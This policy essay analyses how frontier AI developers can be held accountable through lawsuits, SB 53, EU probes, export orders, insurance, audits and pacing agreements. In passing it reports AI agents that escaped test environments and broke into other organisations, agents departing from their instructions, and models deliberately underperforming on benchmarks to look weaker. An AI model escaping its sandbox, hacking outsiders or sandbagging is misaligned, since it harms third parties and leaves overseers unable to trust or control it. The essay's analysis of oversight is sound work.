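OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's models did break into other organisations too. Bonta said in September that his office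 was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But another company's failures are no defence to a claim that OpenAI misled the public.

The suit could also discourage disclosure, since its most striking number came from OpenAI. A lower penalty for companies that report promptly and in full would reduce this risk. The US Justice Department already offers similar leniency to companies that confess to paying foreign bribes.

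### Penalties under SB 53

California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The penalty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that fail to publish or follow a safety framework, make false statements about catastrophic risk or fail to report a critical safety incident. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it.

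If all 80 losses of control had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none of them to the state in time, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million, or 200 times the lowest total in the table. But California officials had said the Hugging Face hack fell below the reporting threshold, and Bonta brought his two claims under older, broader laws.

The duty to follow a published framework may be more useful than the reporting rule because it makes a company's own promises legally binding. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026). The group could complain to the attorney general but could not itself seek the penalty. A developer can also avoid violating its framework by writing an undemanding one.

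New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums could hurt a company just above the revenue threshold, but the largest developers could treat them as a minor expense.

### A request to stop frontier development

Four days before California sued, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under the same Unfair Competition Law. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, a far more drastic remedy than California sought. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

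Those warnings make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. But they don't show that any particular business practice is illegal, and private plaintiffs must also prove that the practice cost them money or property. A judge would then have to define "most advanced", keep the definition up to date and check that five large companies had stopped. The order California wants is easier to grant because an inspector can check whether a test environment is secure.

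### What the European Union can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose AI models and evaluate them. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million.

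The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its questions. If OpenAI answered the Commission the way California says it answered the state's subpoenas, the Commission could fine it for the answers alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the EU's AI Office documents about the summer's incidents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office thought these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission asked leading developers about outside evaluation and monitoring, and about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. It also asked whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU.

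On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission said publicly only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act's wording gives both sides an argument, because it also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks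 that stem from "development".

The exemption does not protect models already on the EU market, so the Commission would have a stronger case if it examined whether the companies had properly assessed the risks of the models they sell in Europe. Even then, the incidents took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine. Although the duties had applied for a year by that date, the companies could argue that the Commission cannot fine them for earlier conduct.

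Politics may limit the Commission more than the law does. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the investigations to add to the tension. A ban would also hurt European businesses that depend on the model, so it is a credible threat only if they can switch to another one.

### How the US government took two models offline

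Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. By that evening, nobody could use Fable 5.

The department used its power over exports. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire explains that the department can privately tell a single company that a product needs an export licence. Giving a controlled product to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

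Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which they feared hackers could use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found that it revealed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

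Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* lists what Anthropic had agreed to in return, including looking for security risks, reporting malicious activity and coordinating with the government on future models.

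The order also seems to have influenced OpenAI, a competitor. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Only weeks earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

A government may need to act this quickly. If a model really could help thousands of people break into hospitals, a lawsuit like California's would come too late. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that Congress has set out in law. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* acknowledges that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

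The main criticism of the administration's review framework is that nobody outside the government can tell how it works. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, points out that the public therefore does not know which models the framework covers, who may see it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Developers cannot prepare to meet a standard they have never seen, and the public cannot tell whether a decision is based on evidence or rewards a friend of the president or punishes a critic.

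### To whom the regulator answers

Regulators should have to account for their decisions too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is an elected official and has to persuade a judge. If the European Commission fines a developer, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commerce Department faces much weaker checks. Congress exempted decisions under its 2018 export control law from most of the usual court review of federal agencies, although a company can still argue that an order was unconstitutional. A company may also hesitate to sue an official whose approval it will need for its next model. Senators have written to the administration about the framework, but it does not have to answer their letters.

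The Atlantic Council proposes requiring officials to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before they suspend a widely used model. They would send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours, the company could appeal, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The June order lasted less than 30 days, so the time limit would have made no difference. Requiring a finding might have prevented the order, if Anthropic described the evidence accurately. Officials may have good reason to keep a technique for defeating safeguards secret, but they could publish the criteria for an order without revealing the technique.

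Regulators can also have an interest in going easy on a company. AI companies based in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a future attorney general might be more hesitant about an order that could drive one of these companies out of the state.

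### Insurers and government buyers

An insurer can demand precautions without a new law or a lawsuit. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured and could refuse to cover dangerous ones. An AI insurer could require a yearly outside audit and charge less if the developer fixed the problems the auditor found.

So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. The Financial Times reported that insurers including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking AI exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A blanket exclusion does little to improve safety, because careful companies lose their cover along with careless ones. It mainly puts pressure on businesses that use AI, which may then ask their suppliers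 to accept more of the risk.

A few specialist insurers make coverage depend on how the insured company behaves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, insures AI agents that have passed an audit against its own standard. But frontier developers can raise billions of dollars from investors and may choose to carry the risk themselves, and then no insurer can demand anything of them. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz also warn that insurers often do little to reduce the risks they cover. Insurance will probably influence frontier developers only if the law requires them to buy it.

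Governments can impose conditions as customers. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless an auditor had examined the developer's test environments, and it could end the contract if the developer later denied the auditor access. Federal agencies can usually end a contract whenever it suits the government. They can also ban a company from new contracts, typically for up to three years, if they find that it more likely than not committed serious misconduct.

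Purchasing power makes developers safer only if the buyer wants safer products. In March 2026, the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for having safeguards by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully automated killing or mass domestic surveillance, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. The company challenged the designation in court.

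### Reputation

Bad publicity usually comes before a court order, but its effect depends on who suffered. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that American companies that had misreported their finances lost over seven times as much from damage to their reputations as from all legal penalties.

By contrast, in a 2005 study of environmental violations, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that polluters lost only about as much value on the stock market as they had to pay in legal penalties. A likely explanation is that customers have less reason to leave a company that has harmed somebody else than investors have to avoid one that has lied to them.

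The Hugging Face break-in looks more like pollution, which harms outsiders, than like false accounts, which mislead a company's own investors. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and ChatGPT worked just as well the next day. OpenAI would probably lose more business if its agents deleted its customers' files. Publicity is a poor substitute for a court or regulator that can make a developer pay for harming outsiders.

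## How accountability could let competing developers cooperate

A fine or court order against one developer can also affect its competitors by giving them more reason to expect that developer to be careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained why this expectation matters. If the first company to release a system gains the most, a company can get ahead by skipping some safety tests, and its rivals then skip some of theirs to keep up. They release their products in much the same order as if they had all been careful, but the products are more dangerous.

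This is a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if they all took care, but each has a reason not to. Such problems can benefit the public, as in a price war, where customers gain because companies cannot coordinate to keep prices high. A race to cut safety work, however, hurts customers and bystanders as well as the companies. Drug makers also hurry to be first, but Askell and colleagues think they take more care mainly because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for dangerous products.

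The argument depends on how valuable it is to be first. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes, and if that helps them enough, nobody needs to rush. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a pessimistic case. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the industry in similar terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" could make AI's risks more acute.

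### An illustrative race

Suppose two developers must each decide how careful to be with their next model. The illustrative numbers here show what one developer gets, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Developer is careless | 4 | 1 |

A developer gains one point by being careless, whatever its rival does. Both developers are therefore careless and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by being careless.

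Trust becomes important if carelessness brings a smaller reward. Suppose the careless winner gets only 2.5, because a serious accident would hurt the winner too. A developer then does better by being careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will also be careful is more than two in three. Good evidence that the rival will be careful could then be enough to make the developer careful, without any penalty. Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five factors that favour cooperation. The other four correspond to the four numbers in the table. Cooperation is more likely when developers gain a lot from mutual care, when a careful company loses little to a careless rival, when a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival, and when mutual carelessness does a lot of harm to both.

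With the original numbers, something has to make carelessness more expensive. Suppose an auditor examines both developers. The auditor catches a careless developer with probability p and wrongly accuses a careful one with probability f, and any finding costs the accused company s. If the rival is careful, a developer does better by being careful when

3 − f × s > 4 − p × s

which simplifies to

(p − f) × s > 1

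The same condition applies if the rival is careless, because carelessness still gains the developer one extra point. If a finding takes away 5 points, the auditor's detection rate must exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 0.2. The next table shows what a developer can expect from five different audits if its rival is careful.

| Audit | p | f | s | Careful developer gets | Careless developer gets |
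|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.15 | 5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Weak, with a harsher penalty | 0.3 | 0.15 | 10 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Useless | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Useless, with a drastic penalty | 0.3 | 0.3 | 100 | −27 | −26 |

A harsher penalty can make up for a weak audit, but not for one that accuses careful and careless developers equally often. Under such an audit, carelessness still comes out one point ahead even if the penalty is multiplied by 20. An audit that passes everyone has the same defect, because it never accuses either kind of developer. The size of the fine also hardly matters if the auditor only checks whether a company has a safety policy on file, since a careless company can have one too.

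Penalties can also be too harsh. Developers can leave a voluntary scheme, and a careful developer will want to leave if it expects to lose more from false accusations than the 2 points it gains from mutual care. The penalty must therefore be more than 1/(p − f), to deter carelessness, but less than 2/f, to keep careful developers in. A penalty can meet both conditions only if p is more than 1.5 times f. For example, if the auditor catches 30% of careless developers and wrongly accuses 25% of careful ones, the penalty must be above 20 to deter carelessness, but careful developers would start leaving at 8.

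### Secret findings, outsiders and a bigger prize

Competitors can impose the penalty in the formula themselves if they learn of a finding. Suppose a developer reacts to a finding against its rival by being careless with its own next three models. The rival gets 1 instead of 3 each time, so it loses 6 without a regulator. If the auditor's findings are secret, competitors can't react and customers won't know to leave, so the penalty may shrink to criticism from the company's own board. But retaliation also hurts the company that retaliates, and a false accusation can trigger it as easily as a true one. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, which can stop one mistake from turning into lasting distrust.

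Companies outside the scheme are a harder problem. Suppose a third developer refuses audits and is careless, so the two audited companies get only the payoffs they would get against a careless rival. A careful member gets 0, minus whatever it loses to false accusations, while a company that leaves the scheme and cuts corners gets 1. The audit still makes care the better choice for members, but they would do better to leave.

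Amodei accepts a limit of this kind. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his view that any slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over Chinese projects that do not slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If that is right, a slower leader would also slow followers that learn from it, but not an outsider that did its own research.

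The model also assumes that a careless winner gets only 4. If it gets W instead, the condition for care to be the better choice against a careful rival becomes

(p − f) × s > W − 3

Suppose the first company to automate AI research could stay ahead for good, and W is 100. Even with a perfect audit, the penalty would have to be more than 97 to deter carelessness, and that might be more than any company could pay. The winner might also be too powerful by then for anyone to collect the penalty. An auditor would therefore have to catch the careless project and get it stopped before it finished.

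Askell and colleagues point out that real companies can also be careful to different degrees, can be careless without meaning to, and may not be able to tell whether a rival has broken an agreement. An auditor's detection rate is undefined until the companies agree on what the auditor should detect.

### What rivals have checked so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses and worrying new capabilities in their models, and about threats such as attempts to break into their systems. A developer that finds a way around its own safeguards can warn the others under the agreement, since their models may have the same weakness.

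The announcement described no way for one member to find out what another was withholding, and no penalty for withholding it. The agreement therefore works best for information that companies already want to share, such as a new method of attack by criminals, which every member wants to stop. A developer has much less reason to tell its rivals that its own managers ignored a warning.

The Frontier Model Forum has also published technical guidance on testing. One method is to ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed. If companies used the same method, they could interpret each other's results, although each would still have to trust that the others had run the test properly.

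OpenAI and Anthropic removed some of their need to trust each other in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some of their outer safeguards for the tests and published the results in August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including planning terrorist attacks, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on most of its tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more but also got more wrong.

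These results are more believable than a company's own claims, partly because each company reported some that favoured its rival. But the tests covered only models already on sale, and the companies had not agreed on what would follow from a bad result. Neither company examined how the other ran its experiments, which is where the break-ins of 2026 began. The exercise also depended on access that a competitor could withdraw. The same month, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary commercial access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though Anthropic said safety testing could continue.

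Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments they made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclose, not what they do. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would get zero, and so would one that left its weights on an open server. A competitor relying on the scores could not tell the two apart, just as it could not with an auditor whose p and f were equal. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish evidence of how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

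Competition can encourage care even without an agreement. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices push others to adopt them. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes an example: when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then often become more interested in that practice. thezvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which pushes its rivals to race as well. Recruits can reward only the practices they can see, so this works better for a published policy than for care taken inside a test environment.

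### The dispute over capability limits

In a September essay, Amodei called on developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up, which people in the industry now call "pacing". Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes three steps: outside reviewers inside each company, common safety standards among democracies, and eventually global agreements. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the idea the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, and that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies may well have given up a lot by pausing, but an outsider cannot easily tell which gave up more, or when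 either should stop again.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure for this purpose in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers train a large model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. During reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and gets rewards for good results. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call the loss:

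loss = −(average of ln q)

Here q is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further major abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

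Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross each one until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One possible milestone is a better tool than today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out the broader principle on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safeguards improved, but would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one.

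The plan still lacks most of what would make it enforceable. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki's post did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Pachocki also set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

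Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, one being that it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. The figures below are from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

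| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Pachocki had already acknowledged this weakness, which is a large one. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

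Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. Companies normally want their models to score well, but under a limit they would want their models to look weaker than they are. According to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. For example, it might move some of the learning from pretraining to a later stage that the measure did not cover.

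Third, a limit on pretraining alone could make models more dangerous, because it would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

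Kaplan would also track finished models' general capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to IT之家, Kaplan also suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies and having developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. These measures are better, but developers could game some of them too. A company can train a finished model to do badly on a benchmark, or a model may do so without being trained to. Anthropic also calculates its own capability scores, so OpenAI would have no more reason to rely on them than Anthropic has to rely on OpenAI's loss figures.

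Computing power is easier for an outsider to count, but it is not a safe substitute. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations. A limit at that level, the threshold in California's SB 53, would not have stopped Anthropic from training those models.

### What a shared measure would need

One company can hold another to a score only if the score means the same thing at both. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of two companies' loss curves can be compared at present, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. An outside body could improve on this by running every developer's model on the same secret collection of text. It could report the loss per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. A model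 trained on similar text would still look stronger than it was.

Small errors matter because the scores are close together. GPT-4.5 and o3 are only 0.026 apart, so an error of 0.03 could reverse their order. A minimum score of 0.70 could have a margin of 0.03, so that a developer was in breach only if its model scored below 0.67. This would protect developers that had met the minimum, but it would also clear some that had not. In the worked example, the margin would reduce both f and p, and it would be worthwhile only if f × s fell by more than p × s.

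A developer also needs to know it is approaching a limit before it crosses it. Loss has an advantage here because, as Kaplan notes, researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. By the time a company has a benchmark score for a finished model, it may already be using the model internally.

Deciding what to limit is also difficult. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies use to make their models more capable. The limit has to slow progress even if companies relabel their work to avoid it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what counts. If the rule exempts safety work, a developer that trains a model on thousands of hacking problems has a strong incentive to call this defensive security research. Westover and Sheffield would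 rather count too much than too little. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but then safety research would use up the allowance as fast as any other work.

No single measure is likely to meet all these requirements, but several together would be harder to fake. Suppose one developer reports a loss of 0.75, yet its finished model beats a rival's model with a loss of 0.70. The developer may be better at reinforcement learning, or it may have made its loss look worse. The rival cannot tell which from the scores. An agreement would have to give someone the right to ask for an explanation, inspect the training records and decide whether the explanation is good enough. An outside auditor is better placed to do this than the rival, who would learn trade secrets in the process.

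### Whether competitors may agree at all

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, a law firm, a pacing agreement could count as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The Justice Department brought such a case in 1969, when it accused the large carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay devices that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the accusation.

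Under antitrust law, a safety motive is a poor defence for an agreement to limit competition. An American engineers' society once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of competitors cannot justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. It does not seem to cover a promise by each company to slow its separate research.

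Much useful cooperation doesn't require such a promise. A developer can hire an auditor, publish the findings and set its own limit without an agreement with any competitor. Kaplan reads Pachocki's proposal as a measure that companies could adopt individually. The legal risk grows if one company announces that it will stop when the others do and the others respond, because a court might infer an agreement. Sharing test methods or warnings about attacks is much safer than agreeing on release dates, provided the companies don't discuss prices or product plans.

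Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the industry's request for an exemption as "a ruse". An exemption broad enough to cover release schedules would deserve that suspicion. A law that imposed the same limit on every frontier developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. It would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary scheme. Amodei makes this argument for regulation in a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

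### Cartels and self-written rules

The American Conservative objects that Amodei's plan would create a cartel. Anthropic can afford evaluators and paperwork that might put a start-up out of business, so rules that slow everyone down could protect the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it. A company in that position may sincerely fear the technology and still benefit from a rule that preserves its lead.

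A scheme can reduce this danger by basing a company's duties on what it builds. A start-up that adapts someone else's small model need not meet the requirements for training the most powerful system in the world. An AAL-1 audit would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. Membership should be open to any company that meets the standard, and competitors should have no say in whether an applicant has met it. Even so, a limit on capability will sometimes stop a newcomer from overtaking the leader by building something better, and supporters should admit this drawback.

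A related complaint is that companies will write easy standards for themselves, for example at the regular meetings promised under the White House Accord. Homeland Security News Wire cites the case of Boeing, which hid limitations of its 737 Max while under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

The nuclear and chemical industries suggest that inspection makes a difference when competitors regulate themselves. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit and rate each plant. The public doesn't see the ratings, but chief executives hear them at a private meeting and the industry's insurer takes them into account. The chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in the United States in 1988, and for years it did not require members to get outside certification. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran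 and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that participating companies' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

Askell and colleagues suggest that the nuclear scheme did better because a government regulator backed it and could impose real sanctions. It probably also helped that operators knew their peers' ratings, which shows that findings can have an effect without being public if the right people learn of them. AI developers should not expect the same success. Most nuclear operators were local monopolies when the institute began, so they had much less to gain from a competitor's delay than OpenAI or Anthropic does, and another accident anywhere could have closed all their plants.

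Penalties can also make companies share less, because rivals can use a company's disclosures against it. METR's investigators had a similar worry about their report on OpenAI.

A lower penalty for companies that report their own failures would help. In the worked example, a careless developer that says nothing under the good audit has a 0.5 chance of losing 5, an expected loss of 2.5, so it will confess only if the penalty for confessing is smaller than that. But if that penalty were 1.5 or less, a developer could cut corners, confess and do at least as well as a careful one. A penalty of 2 would encourage confession and still deter carelessness. If the auditor caught only a quarter of careless developers, the expected loss from silence would be just 1.25, and no penalty for confessing could do both. Leniency therefore cannot replace a good auditor, because companies have little reason to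 confess failures that are unlikely to be found.

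## How accountability could support agreements between governments

A government that breaks a promise to another government usually will not face a judge, though a company that hides its failures might. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and it has no police to enforce its judgments. In most agreements between states, the forum is therefore the other party, and its main sanction is to stop keeping its own side of the agreement.

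In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. No court could order Russia to let American inspectors back in. The United States responded by withholding its own data, so each country knew less about the other's weapons.

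### What a company owes its state and what a state owes its partners

OpenAI has to answer to California's courts. If the United States signed an agreement on AI with China, the American government would separately have to answer to China for what OpenAI did. If American law required developers to keep logs, hire auditors and report incidents, the government could use the results as evidence to show China. Without such a law, it would have to vouch for companies it had never checked.

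However, a partner government will not accept this evidence without question. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes a government overseeing its own companies from one checking another country. In the second case, the developer's own government may help it cheat, including by providing skilled hackers. An American auditor's certificate would therefore reassure the US government more than the Chinese government. One remedy is for companies to send the foreign partner cryptographic fingerprints of their tamper-evident logs every day, which would expose later changes without revealing the logs' contents.

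The partner also has to work out whether a company broke the rules on its own or with its government's approval. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring governments to report violations on their territory. Whether a government reported a violation promptly would then be evidence of whether it was complicit. But a government may fail to report a violation because it does not know about it, and even the company involved may be slow to find out. Anthropic took about seven months to notice that one of its models had broken into other organisations' computers. A government's silence is therefore good evidence of complicity only if domestic law requires companies to look for incidents and report them.

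### From a declaration to a response

Suppose two countries agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^27 calculations until both have tested the previous one. First, one country declares that it has 500,000 AI chips in five data centres and describes, in confidence, what it uses them for.

The other country then checks that the chips did the declared work, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no undeclared data centres exist. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, point out that a country that wants to cheat will evade whichever check is weakest. If the monitors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, a sensible cheat will build a hidden data centre and face a 20% risk of being caught.

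Small gaps in monitoring matter less if the forbidden activity is large. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, all 500,000 chips together could reach the limit in about two months. If the monitors could account for only 90% of the chips' work, reaching the limit using the remaining 10% would take about 19 months. That may be slow enough for someone to notice, although a developer with more efficient methods could do a lot of damage with a smaller model.

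Inspectors visit the sites to count chips and check that nobody has tampered with the instruments. Some of what they find will be hard to interpret. For example, power use 12% higher than expected could come from a secret training run or from badly written software. Baker and colleagues propose first asking for an explanation, then moving on, if necessary, to a focused investigation, closer monitoring of the site, a temporary shutdown of the chips and partial penalties. The agreement could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

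If the violation is serious, the other country can abandon its own limits, impose sanctions or stop selling chips, but it may do none of these. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. In 1983, for example, the United States discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union did not admit the violation until 1989, and the United States stayed in the treaty throughout. The Soviets agreed to dismantle the radar, so waiting was not clearly a mistake, but a country has less reason to comply if it expects the other side to tolerate a violation for years.

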